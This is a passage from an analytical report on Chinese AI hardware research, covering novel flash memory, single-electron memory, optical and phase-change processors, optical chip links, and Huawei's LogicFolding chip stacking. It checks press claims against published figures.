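At 400 picoseconds per operation, PoX can perform 2.5 billion operations a second, the figure given in Sixth Tone's *Flash of the Future* (2025). Fudan University's *Researchers develop flash memory device* (2025) and Zhou Wenting's *Picosecond memory device unveiled* (2025), in China Daily, mistakenly give 25 billion. The university's page also quotes Zhou Peng comparing PoX to a device that works a billion times in the blink of an eye, which fits the lower figure. A billion operations would take 0.4 seconds at 2.5 billion a second, about as long as a slow blink, but only 0.04 seconds at 25 billion, which is too short.

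The 2.5 billion figure is one second divided by the pulse length. It leaves out the time a memory chip needs to select the cell, erase it when necessary and check the result.

The best PoX cell survived 5.5 million cycles of writing and erasing. At full speed, it would use them up almost immediately:

5.5 million × 400 picoseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

Counting the erase pulse too would double this to 4.4 milliseconds. Three other cells, tested with 20-nanosecond pulses, lasted 250,000, 750,000 and 3 million cycles. Xiang and colleagues expect shorter pulses to do less damage, but the group's later summary, *Electronic Devices and System Integration in the Post-Moore Era* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2025), gives the more cautious figure of over 100,000 cycles.

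To last five years, a memory cell that endures 5.5 million cycles could be rewritten once every 29 seconds, and one that endures 100,000 could be rewritten once every 26 minutes. Either rate is plenty for a model's weights, which an operator might replace once a day at most, but far too slow for the intermediate results of a calculation, which a processor may overwrite thousands of times a second.

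Some AI data falls in between, such as the "key-value cache", where a model generating text stores results for each earlier token and rereads them for every new one. Each entry is written once per conversation. If the system reused the space every minute, cells that last 5.5 million write cycles would survive for about ten years, but cells that last 100,000 would fail within ten weeks.

### What a language model needs from its memory

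An AI system needs enough memory to hold the model and enough bandwidth to read it quickly. Suppose a model has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, from memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second:

4,000 gigabytes per second / 100 gigabytes per token = 40 tokens per second

A single stream of text can't exceed this limit, however fast the processor is, unless the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Sharing each memory fetch among many users doesn't raise the limit. On a Rubin GPU with 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, it would be 192 tokens a second.

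This calculation doesn't include the time to write a cell, because generating text leaves the weights unchanged. Read speed depends on both the time to read a cell and the number of cells the memory can read at once, and the same is true of write speed. A flash chip that writes 16 kilobytes at a time, taking 75 microseconds for each write, stores about 1.7 billion bits a second, while a single PoX cell at its theoretical maximum would store 2.5 billion.

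Ordinary silicon flash can also supply high bandwidth if enough of it works in parallel. The American company SanDisk has announced "high-bandwidth flash", meant to match HBM's bandwidth and give a GPU up to 4 terabytes of memory, according to a headline linked from the comments on Tom's Hardware's *World's fastest Flash memory developed*.

### The kilobit chip

Fudan researchers next took on the harder problem of making many cells work together. In *A full-featured 2D flash chip enabled by system integration*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a memory array on top of a conventional silicon chip that controls it. This is difficult because a finished silicon chip has a rough surface, and a channel a few atoms thick cracks easily. The team cleaned the surface, laid the flexible channel material over it, and packaged the chip at room temperature to avoid damage.

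The chip uses a different kind of cell from PoX, with channels made of molybdenum disulphide instead of graphene, and it writes by tunnelling instead of hot-carrier injection. Nobody has yet shown a 400-picosecond write in a working array.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 32 × 32 cells, or 1,024 bits |
| Working cells | 94.34% |
| Write pulse | 500 nanoseconds on the chip, 20 in tests of single cells |
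| Clock speed | 5 megahertz |
| Endurance | 10,000 to 100,000 cycles |
| Data retention | 10 years at 54.8 °C, extrapolated |

The 500-nanosecond write takes 1,250 times as long as PoX's. The cells could work faster, but the control circuits needed about 60 nanoseconds just to raise the voltage. The clearest evidence for the new material is a control experiment in which Liu and colleagues built a silicon cell with the same storage layers and layout. It needed 5 microseconds to do what the molybdenum disulphide cell did in 20 nanoseconds, so the new channel made writing 250 times as fast. However, their comparison with other devices also includes a silicon cell that writes in 20 nanoseconds by hot-carrier injection, and the title of the paper on that cell gives its endurance as 10^10 cycles.

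The 94.34% yield is the share of cells that worked within a single chip, where 58 of 1,024 failed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers achieve breakthrough integration of 2D materials on standard silicon chips* describes this yield as rivalling commercial silicon production, but manufacturers normally count the share of chips that work. At the same failure rate, a gigabyte would contain about 450 million bad bits, far more than spare cells and error correction could reasonably handle.

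Whether the new memory saves energy also depends on what it is compared with. Writing a bit takes 0.644 picojoules in the cell, based on a simulated current. Liu and colleagues list 27 to 100 picojoules for silicon flash that writes by hot-carrier injection, but only 0.01 for the slower NAND flash used in storage drives.

Density may be the largest gap. The cells are now 2 micrometres apart, and Liu and colleagues discuss reducing this to about 180 nanometres. A square millimetre would then hold some 31 million bits, while a 280-layer NAND design that Xiang and colleagues cite holds 28.5 billion in the same area. At 180 nanometres, even a 4-gigabyte model for a phone would need over 1,000 square millimetres of cells, more than the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

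### One electron per bit

The 2026 result points towards much smaller cells. Jiang Qingling (2026) explains in *“一电子、一比特”，单电子存储器来了！* (*China Science Daily*) that an advanced DRAM cell needs about 200,000 electrons to represent a bit, and a 3D NAND cell needs 100 to 500. Fudan's new device, Guiyi, needs one electron and has a graphene channel and a gate about 20 nanometres long.

A stored electron shifts the threshold voltage by its charge divided by the cell's capacitance, so a smaller capacitance gives a larger signal. A silicon device from 1997 held its shift for about five seconds, and the shift was only 55 millivolts because stray capacitance at the edges of the gate reduced it. The Fudan group put the source, channel and drain in one flat sheet of graphene and moved the metal contacts away. In simulations, this cut stray capacitance to about 2.4% of the total. Each electron in the graphene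 device shifts the threshold by about half a volt at room temperature, and the states remained stable throughout a 5,000-second test.

A signal nine times as large from a single electron is impressive physics, but the headline of *Chinese chip stores data with a single electron, breaking AI memory bottleneck* (Shi, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, claims much more. The article also says the technology makes it possible to run language models on phones without the AI "losing its memory" during conversations. How much of a conversation a model can use depends partly on the space available for the key-value cache, and a single-electron cell helps with that only if manufacturers can pack billions of them onto a chip.

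Moving fewer electrons would save only part of a memory's energy, because much of it goes into charging the wires that select and read a cell. Zhou Peng told Jiang that moving one electron instead of 200,000 would cut energy use exponentially, but a one-electron cell would still need those wires. NAND flash already uses several hundred times fewer electrons than DRAM and has not replaced it. A bit stored in one electron would also be lost if that electron escaped.

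The group's timetable has shifted between announcements. Fudan University's *Breakthrough in 2D flash chip achieved* (2025) describes plans for a pilot production line and megabyte-scale memory within three to five years. Fudan University's *触达理论极限！复旦量子闪存技术登Science* (2026) promises a product in one to three years. A few weeks later, Zhou told Jiang that practical use might begin in three to five years if the engineering goes well, starting with prototypes of 10 to over 100 megabits. The longer estimate seems more realistic. A 100-megabit chip would hold 12.5 megabytes, and matching one Rubin GPU's memory would take 23,000 of them.

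### Where it could help first

The most natural use of non-volatile memory in AI is storing weights. Operators rewrite them rarely, so even 10,000 write cycles would allow daily updates for 27 years. A phone or sensor that uses AI only occasionally could also switch its memory off between uses and restart without reloading the model. The first products would probably be small models in low-power devices, because such models need megabytes of memory instead of gigabytes.

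The larger potential gain comes from putting memory directly above the processor. In *中国科学家在存储芯片的新突破，有望实现换道超车提升算力*, for the business outlet Yicai, Jin Yezi (2026) reports that moving data often takes several times as much power as computing with it. Building the memory on top of the computing circuits could shorten the distance data travels to around 100 nanometres. The kilobit chip already demonstrates the basic step of placing a memory layer on top of a working silicon circuit.

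Such a design could also get far more bandwidth from slow cells. Liu and colleagues discuss arrays of 128 kilobits, with 512 rows of 256 cells. A 100-gigabyte model would fill about 6 million of them. If all the arrays could read at once, one row at a time, at the 400 nanoseconds per read used in tests of the present cells, the system would read the whole model in 0.2 milliseconds, and the limit would rise from 40 tokens a second to about 5,000. Power and heat would rule out anything close to that, and at 180-nanometre spacing the cells would cover 30 maximum-size chips. Still, the calculation shows that the number of connections between memory and processor matters much more than a 400-picosecond write.

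Flash cells can also do the multiplication themselves, like the resistive cells in Peking University's device. *Ultrafast and stable flash memory with metal nanocrystals* (2025) demonstrated simple logic circuits built from cells that last over 20,000 cycles. These cells would suit fixed weights, as long as the stored levels didn't drift.

Replacing HBM is much harder. It would matter a great deal to China because foreign companies dominate HBM production, and Zhou presents two-dimensional materials as a way to overtake them rather than follow them in silicon. The table compares one of the eight HBM stacks on a Rubin GPU with the best figure from any of Fudan's devices.

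| | One HBM stack | Fudan's best |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 36 gigabytes | 128 bytes |
| Read bandwidth | 2.4 terabytes a second | About 10 megabytes a second |
| Writes per cell | 160 billion, if rewritten 1,000 times a second for five years | 5.5 million, in a single PoX cell |

More and larger arrays could close most of the gap in capacity and bandwidth. They wouldn't improve endurance, which has to rise about 29,000-fold for that workload. A replacement would also have to tolerate the heat beside a busy processor, which can exceed the 54.8 °C at which the kilobit chip's data should last ten years. Shorter retention would be acceptable in working memory, but rewriting the data more often would wear out the cells sooner.

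Manufacturing is the other open question. *Realization of ultrahigh-speed (~ 20 ns) non-volatile memory devices*, a 2021 paper from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, named the growth of large, high-quality sheets of two-dimensional material as the main challenge. Laboratories have since grown molybdenum disulphide films on 12-inch wafers, the standard size in modern chip factories, but the Fudan chip used single-crystal material from 4-inch wafers. Fudan University expects future chips to cost no more than mainstream products because they take fewer complicated steps to make than silicon chips, but a pilot production line would be the first real test of that.

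## What have China's optical and brain-inspired processors shown?

Light can compute the same weighted sums as a grid of resistors, in about the time it takes to cross the device. Chinese universities have used this to build processors that classify and generate images. In July 2026, Peking University researchers reported two more results: a memory-based chip that maps the surface of the brain and a way to link ordinary chips with light. All four results included a comparison with a GPU.

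| Device | Task | Compared with | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, Tsinghua University, 2023 | Sorting photographs into three classes, one at a time | Nvidia A100 | 3,000 |
| LightGen, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2025 | Generating and editing images | Nvidia A100 | Over 100 |
| Brain-modelling chip, Peking University, 2026 | Reconstructing the surface of the brain | Nvidia A100 | 50 to 478 |
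| Optical links, Peking University, 2026 | Removing noise from small images | Unnamed GPU | Over 100 |

The A100 dates from 2020. For ACCEL and the optical links, the published figures also imply that the GPU ran at less than 1% of its peak speed. None of the devices comes close to running a large language model. Of these devices, the optical links matter most for frontier AI, because data centres already send data between machines as light.

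### How light multiplies a matrix

A light wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in its cycle). Two equal waves that arrive in step add up to a wave of twice the amplitude. If they arrive half a cycle apart, they cancel.

Suppose light passes through a glass plate etched to different depths. Each point on the plate delays the light by a different amount. The light then spreads out, so every detector behind the plate receives some from every point. The light field at detector i is

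Eᵢ = Dᵢ₁m₁x₁ + Dᵢ₂m₂x₂ + … + Dᵢₙmₙxₙ

Here x is the light arriving at each point, m is the delay the plate adds there, and D is the effect of travelling from that point to the detector. This is a matrix multiplication in which each weight is the product of a D and an m. The designers choose the delays by training a simulation of the device, but the D terms follow from the geometry.

Other devices use a tunable component, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It splits light between two paths, delays one of them and recombines the two. The share of the light that leaves by the first exit is

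share = cos²(phase difference / 2)

An interferometer sends all the light to its first exit when the light waves from its two paths are in step, and to its second when they are half a cycle apart. Each interferometer mixes two signals, and a mesh of them can multiply by a larger matrix. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs about half a million interferometers, even in the simplest case, where the mesh only redistributes the light.

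Multiplication is easier for an optical processor than the non-linear step that a neural network also needs between its layers. Without that step, two layers are equivalent to one, because B(Ax) is the same as (BA)x. Light beams barely affect one another in glass or silicon, so designers often use a light detector, whose response is non-linear because its current is proportional to the square of the light's field. But the detector's output is electrical, so it has to be turned back into light for the next optical layer.

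Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off*, describe the resulting dilemma. Keeping the signal optical preserves speed but restricts the tasks a chip can do, while electronic modules widen the range of tasks but add delay and use power. The 2022 paper *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* describes a chip that uses the first approach. Light passed through 91 layers of optical components without amplification, and the researchers had to control 169 active devices. Each component lost less than 0.1 decibels; at exactly 0.1, only 12% of the light would reach the end.

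Changing the weights is also slow or impossible. Weights etched into a glass plate are fixed, and liquid-crystal screens that do the same job typically refresh at most about a thousand times a second. A GPU runs a large model by loading each layer's weights in turn. An optical chip that can't swap weights quickly needs enough hardware to hold the whole model.

### ACCEL and the 3,000-fold claim

*All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023) describes ACCEL, a chip that avoids most analogue-to-digital conversion by keeping its electronics analogue as well as its optics. Light from an image passes through two etched glass masks and lands on a 32 × 32 grid of light detectors. Each detector sends its current to one of two wires, depending on whether its weight is +1 or −1. The currents on each wire add up, and the difference between the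 wires gives the score for one class. The system repeats this for each class and picks the highest score.

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the electronic chip on its 180 nm process, which is far behind the leading edge. The optics were less compact, with light travelling 28.5 centimetres from the first mask to the detectors in the two-mask experiment.

The main test used photographs of sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes. ACCEL identified 82% correctly, compared with 85.3% for a digital version of LeNet-5, a small neural network from the 1990s. ACCEL took 72 nanoseconds and used 4.38 nanojoules per image. An A100 running a digital network of the same accuracy took about 3,600 times as long (0.26 milliseconds) and used about 4 million times as much energy (18.5 millijoules).

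*Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster*, a press report on Tsinghua University's site, links the speed-up to a different number, ACCEL's 4.6 petaFLOPS (4.6 × 10^15 operations a second). That is 3.7 times an A100's 8-bit "sparse" peak of 1.25 × 10^15, which assumes that the A100 can skip zeros. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023) gives the 3.7 figure after a correction.

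Even 4.6 petaFLOPS is a high estimate of ACCEL's speed. Chen and colleagues count 328 million operations per image, which matches two operations for each entry in a matrix pairing every point on one mask with every detector. That matrix has 164 million entries, but training can adjust only the 160,000 delays on each mask. Chen and colleagues therefore also count the operations LeNet would need for the same accuracy, which is 21.7 million. By that count, ACCEL's speed is 301 trillion operations a second, slightly below the A100's ordinary 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.

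At that peak, the A100 would finish 21.7 million operations in 70 nanoseconds, almost exactly ACCEL's time. It took 0.26 milliseconds, running at about 0.03% of its peak, because a GPU that handles one tiny image at a time spends nearly all its time starting jobs and moving data. A data centre would instead give it thousands of images at once. But a car or factory robot that has to react to a single image can't wait for a batch, so ACCEL's short delay would be an advantage there.

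The press report said that ACCEL might soon appear in wearable devices, electric cars or smart factories. No such product seems to have appeared in the three years since, although MakeSens, a chip company that one of the researchers co-founded, took part in the project. ACCEL has mainly led to more research, including the Tsinghua group's Taichi (2024), which combines diffraction with a tunable 8 × 8 interferometer mesh. According to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), Taichi sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with 91.89% accuracy.

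Taichi's reported efficiency is 160 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 74,800 trillion for ACCEL. The two teams may have counted operations differently, but the drop of more than 400-fold is consistent with harder tasks needing more electronics.

### LightGen and the Shanghai laboratory

ACCEL's first author, Chen Yitong, now leads a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its LightGen chip is the most ambitious recent Chinese optical processor, because it generates images instead of only classifying them. Image generators usually compress a picture into a short list of numbers, alter the list and expand it again. Optical chips have usually had to convert light into electrical signals and back to change the amount of data in this way. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how LightGen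 does it in light, using an "optical latent space".

Lightelligence's *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026) describes LightGen, a chip with over 2 million photonic neurons. A neuron in a diffractive network is just a point that alters the passing light. The team developed a training method that doesn't need a correct output for every example. In experiments, LightGen generated high-resolution images, removed noise, changed an image's style, and created and edited three-dimensional scenes. The paper reports measured speed and energy efficiency more than 100 times those of "state-of-the-art electronic chips".

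Zhang Tong's *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster* calls LightGen's rival "Nvidia's market leader". Techdatorom's *Chinese researchers develop optical AI chip outperforming Nvidia A100* identifies it as the A100, which was five years old by then. The same article gives LightGen's throughput as 35,700 trillion operations a second, and its efficiency as 664 trillion operations a second per watt. That throughput is only about twice the 8-bit peak of a Rubin GPU, though LightGen would draw just 54 watts. The comparison also depends on how the team counted optical operations, since the counting method made a 15-fold difference for ACCEL.

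Optical chips advanced quickly in two years, from sorting photos into three classes to generating images, but they are still very far from running a language model. Kimi K2 has 500,000 times as many parameters as LightGen has neurons. Language models also rely on attention, a step that multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text being processed, so a fixed optical pattern can't hold either one.

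On 10 June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University launched the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems, which will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a joint effort with the photonics company Lightelligence, whose shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong that April.

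Its director, Zou Weiwen, is more cautious than the coverage. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zou called optical computing "an important pathway" to greater computing power, with advantages in bandwidth, delay and energy, but said that researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the technology can reach its theoretical performance. Sun and colleagues, the LightGen team at the same university, similarly write that strong non-linear operations, programmability, scalability and low noise are still difficult to achieve purely in optics.

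Such hardware develops slowly. Lightelligence, for example, demonstrated a board that recognised handwritten digits in 2019, a hybrid optical-electronic system called PACE in 2021, and introduced a compute card in March 2025.

### A chip that maps the brain

Peking University's other analogue result uses electrical memory cells and no light. The chip reconstructs the shape of a brain as a three-dimensional mesh of the folded surfaces of its grey and white matter, which could help surgeons navigate or doctors screen for Alzheimer's disease. The university's headline, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), and Chik's *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (2026) misleadingly suggest that the chip works like a brain.

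The method is a neural dynamical system, in which a neural network calculates how each point on a surface should move. In its simplest form, the calculation repeats

new position = old position + step size × velocity

until the surface has the right shape. After each step, the system estimates the error and shortens the step if the error is too large. A GPU is poorly suited to this, since each step has to wait for the one before and most of the GPU's cores have little to do.

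A team led by Yang Yuchao built a 40 nm chip that computes in phase-change memory, with computing arrays that cover 0.28 square millimetres. The researchers precisely control conductance drift, a nuisance in most analogue chips, and use it in the calculation. The abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports 2.12 milliseconds per iteration, with an error tolerance of one in ten million.

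According to the abstract, the chip's advantage over an A100 was 50 to 478 times for the complete task, based on "hardware measurements and simulations". The headline figure is therefore the top of a wide range and partly simulated. The comparison with other chips specialised for these calculations is more informative about the design. The new chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast as those chips and used 12 to 25 times less power.

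These are good results for medical imaging, but they have almost no bearing on training language models, because that training doesn't involve solving equations of this kind.

### Why optical links are closer to use

In the second result of July 2026, electronics did the arithmetic and light only carried data. Shu Haowen, Wang Xingjun and colleagues at Peking University connected five FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Ashok describes in *All-Optical Supernode Boosts AI Chip Communication* how they spread the five layers of an image-denoising network across the chips. Each chip passed its results straight to the next through a 400-gigabit-per-second transceiver and a 16 × 16 optical switch. While one chip worked on the second layer of an image, another could start the first layer of the next image, and no chip had to keep writing results to memory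 and fetching them back.

The system processed 1,000 images of 32,768 bits each in 105 microseconds, according to Electronics For You's *Optical Chip Link Accelerates AI Inference*. A GPU with a peak of 16.96 teraFLOPS took 15.6 milliseconds, or 148 times as long. The FPGAs' combined peak was 1.969 teraFLOPS, which is why Zhang Tong's *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (2026) claims they needed one-ninth of the computing resources.

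Even at peak speed, the FPGAs could have performed at most 207 million operations in 105 microseconds. The GPU could have done that work in 12 microseconds, so if it ran the same network, it was running at less than 0.1% of its peak. Sending all 1,000 images over one 400-gigabit link takes 82 microseconds, so the FPGA system was working at close to the speed of its links.

The experiment is a good demonstration of a well-designed pipeline, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of optical links, which would require a comparison with the same five FPGAs connected by copper. Optical links also wouldn't make a large GPU cluster running a large model 100 times faster, because its processors already do useful work for a substantial share of the time.

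Still, optical links avoid most of the problems that hold back optical arithmetic. They have no weights to store, need no non-linear step, and convert signals between electricity and light only at the two ends. Digital links also tolerate errors far better. An interferometer in a switch needs only two settings, one for each path the light can take, while one that represents a weight may need hundreds of precise settings.

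Leakage between channels is a bigger problem for analogue calculation than for switching digital signals. In *Versatile silicon integrated photonic processor* (2025), a switch built from interferometers leaked between 0.01% and 1% of the light's power into the wrong outputs at its central wavelength. A receiver can still tell a 1 from a 0 with 1% interference. In an analogue calculation that represents numbers by optical power, a 1% leak would cause an error in the result, limiting it to six or seven bits of precision.

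Optical links also have an established market. Copper cables can carry data at these rates for only a few metres, but light can travel hundreds of metres through fibre with little loss. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports that China already manufactures silicon photonic transceiver chips for 100 to 400 gigabits per second. The Chinese chipmaker Biren presented an optically connected architecture for its accelerators at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Converge Digest.

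Researchers are adding functions to the links themselves. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) proposes building a small optical switch with three paths into each transceiver, so that operators can rearrange the connections in a language-model cluster without moving cables. In June 2026, the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced a chip that corrects distorted signals while they are still light, at up to 1.6 terabits a second (*CUHK develops all optical signal processor to break AI data centre transmission bottleneck*). The chip also does optical computing, but in a simple form that fits into equipment data centres already buy.

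Peking University's switch still needs more capacity. Its total of 6.4 terabits (0.8 terabytes) a second is less than a third of what a single Rubin GPU can exchange with the others in its rack. The team's next steps include faster transceivers and co-packaged optics, which put the optical components in the same package as the processor. Better links would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have to spread each training run over more accelerators because theirs are slower.

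## Can Huawei make up for older chipmaking machines by stacking circuits?

China needs faster chips as well as better links between them, and Huawei is trying to make them without EUV lithography. On 25 May 2026 it presented the "Tau scaling law", a plan to speed up electronics by reducing signal delays instead of shrinking transistors. Its main technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two bonded layers of silicon. Huawei says this fits 55% more transistors into each square millimetre on the same process node, and that by 2031 its chips will be as dense as those of a 1.4 nm node.

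Huawei already sells a phone processor that uses LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro. By Huawei's measurements, the chip is faster than its predecessor and uses much less power for the same work. But it contains about 1.7 times as much silicon, so Huawei gets fewer chips from each wafer. AI accelerators are not due to use the technique until around 2030.

### Scaling time instead of size

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, sets out the plan in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). She argues that smaller transistors were only ever a means of saving time, because they switch sooner and signals have less far to travel. Engineers should therefore measure progress by τ (tau), the characteristic delay of a transistor, a circuit, a chip or a whole computer system. Each generation divides the delay by a factor α:

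new τ = old τ / α

In Huawei's experience, α is about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems. The equation predicts nothing by itself, since α is whatever the engineers manage to achieve. Like Moore's law, the Tau law is a target for an industry.

LogicFolding applies the idea to circuits. On each tick of a processor's clock, signals leave one set of storage elements, pass through a chain of logic gates and reach the next set. The slowest chain limits the clock speed, and much of its delay comes from the wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so for a plain wire

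delay ∝ resistance × capacitance ∝ length²

Halving a wire's length cuts its delay to a quarter. Designers can speed up a long wire by adding amplifiers called buffers, but these take up space and use power. If some gates sit directly above others, a signal can travel a few micrometres between layers instead of along a long wire.

For this to work, the layers need many connections between them. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, in which a machine aligns two polished wafers, presses them together and heats them until the insulating surfaces bond and the copper pads fuse. He Tingbo's second paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), reports that the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips. That spacing allows about 44 times as many connections in the same area.

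The spacing between pads matters because the wires in a chip's top layer are only about 0.72 micrometres apart. If the pads are much further apart, signals have to travel sideways to reach them, which adds back some of the wire that folding removes. Huawei reports that folding a representative core shortened its wires by about 30% and removed more than half of the buffers that distribute the clock signal.

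### What "55% more transistors" counts

Huawei calculates density from the size of a standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic:

density = 2 / (gate spacing × cell height)

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured both dimensions on the previous Kirin chip in its teardown laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a gate spacing of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm. From these, the formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, almost the same as Huawei's starting figure of 155 million. Huawei's figure is therefore sound, but it describes perfectly packed cells and isn't a count of the transistors in the chip. A weighted measure better suited to comparing processes gives 113 million.

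With LogicFolding, Huawei's figure rises from 155 million to 238 million. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* calculates the increase as 53.5%, which Huawei has usually rounded up to 55%. Huawei took three years to get from 126 million to 155 million by ordinary means, according to KrASIA's *Huawei proposes tau scaling law to extend chip advances beyond Moore's law*.

But the figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre comes from dividing the total on two layers by the area of one. Each square millimetre of silicon holds an average of 119 million, 23% fewer than before. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint, but the chipmaker still has to pay for both layers.

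Huawei's figures for single blocks show the same thing. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core's area fell to 62.5% of its previous size, and suggests that this makes manufacturing easier. But if the core fills both layers, it needs 2 × 0.625 = 1.25 times as much silicon. The 62.5% figure seems to apply only to the main processor core, because it is consistent with that core's power figures. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* that power fell by 41% and power per unit of area by 5.6%, which matches 0.59 / 0.625 = 0.944.

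The 2031 target uses the same density measure. He Tingbo's first paper sets it at over 400 million transistors per square millimetre, although another passage describes a rise "toward 400" over the years to 2035. Three layers at today's average of 119 million would give 357 million, so each layer would also have to become 12% denser to reach 400 million. STEEL Team and colleagues convert Huawei's roadmap to the weighted measure and get 215 million in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. They think the sudden jump implies a third layer, some use of EUV or a much more aggressive use of DUV.

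Even if Huawei meets the target, its transistors would not be as fast or efficient as those of a real 1.4 nm node. Other companies can also stack their chips. STEEL Team and colleagues use Huawei's method to calculate a theoretical 460 million for AMD's MI450X accelerator in 2026, well above their figure for Huawei in 2031.

### How much silicon the Kirin 9050 Pro uses

IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which covers photographs of the finished Kirin 9050 Pro, reports that the analysis firm Kurnal Insights found two dies (pieces of silicon), each 11.13 by 10.84 mm. The previous chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, had one die of about 140 square millimetres, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.

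| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | About 140 mm² | 121 mm² |
| Total silicon | About 140 mm² | 241 mm² |
| Chips per 300 mm wafer | About 450 | About 260 (525 from two wafers) |
| Working chips per wafer, at 0.2 fatal defects per cm² | About 340 | About 160 |

The footprint shrank by 14%, far less than the processor core's 37.5%, and total silicon rose 1.7-fold. IT之家 instead compares the new chip with a 122-square-millimetre Kirin 9030S, which would make the increase in silicon almost twofold.

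Stacking magnifies manufacturing losses, as the illustrative defect rate in the bottom row shows. At that rate, 79% of single dies would work. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't pick out the bad dies first, so a good die may be bonded to a bad one, and only 62% of the pairs would work.

Stacking might still save wafers made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. Analysts believe the upper die uses N+3 and the lower one uses the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei would then get 525 upper dies from each N+3 wafer, compared with 450 of the old chips, which would help if N+3 wafers were in short supply and N+2 wafers weren't.

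### Where the power savings come from

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). He Tingbo's second paper, published days earlier, compares the chip with the 9030 Pro. At equal performance, the 9050 Pro's main processor core used 41% less power, its graphics processor 58% less and its neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models, 66% less.

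Most of a chip's power goes into charging and discharging its wires and transistors:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

For a fixed amount of work, energy use depends mainly on capacitance and the square of the voltage. Huawei lowered the NPU's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which alone would cut power to 0.42 of its original level, a 58% reduction. The reported figure is 0.34, a further 19% reduction, which is about what one would expect from shorter wires. In the main processor core, a lower voltage and a 9% lower clock speed explain nearly all the saving. He Tingbo writes that the voltage reduction contributed more than the shorter wires did.

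Folding helped the main core run at a lower voltage, because shorter paths leave more time for slower transistors to switch. The NPU's voltage fell largely because Huawei added hardware. The new NPU has four big cores, up from one big core and two small ones, so it can do the same work at a 63% lower clock speed. Huawei's power figures also imply how much the NPU's area changed.

| Block, at equal performance | Power | Power per unit of footprint | Implied footprint | Silicon, if both layers are full |
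|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | −66% | −73% | 1.26 times | 2.5 times |
| Main processor core | −41% | −5.6% | 0.625 times | 1.25 times |
| Signal processor | −25% | +24% | 0.6 times | 1.2 times |

At full speed the NPU performs 70 trillion operations a second, up from 29 trillion. That is 2.4 times the throughput from up to 2.5 times the silicon, so stacking seems to have added little or nothing to AI computing power per square millimetre of silicon.

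The energy saving is still valuable, because by the same formula the NPU at full speed would do 2.4 times the work of its predecessor while using only about a third more power. But a flat NPU with 2.5 times the silicon could also have saved energy by running more slowly at a lower voltage. To isolate the benefit of folding, Huawei would need to compare the new chip with a flat one containing the same amount of silicon, but its published comparison is with the much smaller 9030 Pro.

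Huawei also describes the power savings inconsistently. 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reports official figures from November showing a 66% rise in the NPU's energy efficiency, but using 66% less power for the same work would be a 194% rise. The voltages in He Tingbo's paper fit the larger improvement.

Huawei made all of these power measurements itself, and it started far behind Apple. STEEL Team and colleagues found that one of Apple's low-power cores was 20% faster than the 9030 Pro's fastest core on integer calculations, while drawing 1 watt compared with the Huawei core's 4.5. If the 41% saving carried over to that test, Huawei's new core would need 2.7 watts to match the old one's speed, and Apple's core would still be about three times as efficient. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, estimates that the new chip narrows Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three.

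### What is in the lower layer?

Huawei defines LogicFolding as splitting the gates of a single circuit between stacked layers, with the designer treating the bond between them like another layer of wiring. This is more ambitious than putting one finished chip on top of another. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open a Kirin 9050 Pro to see how much of this Huawei had achieved.

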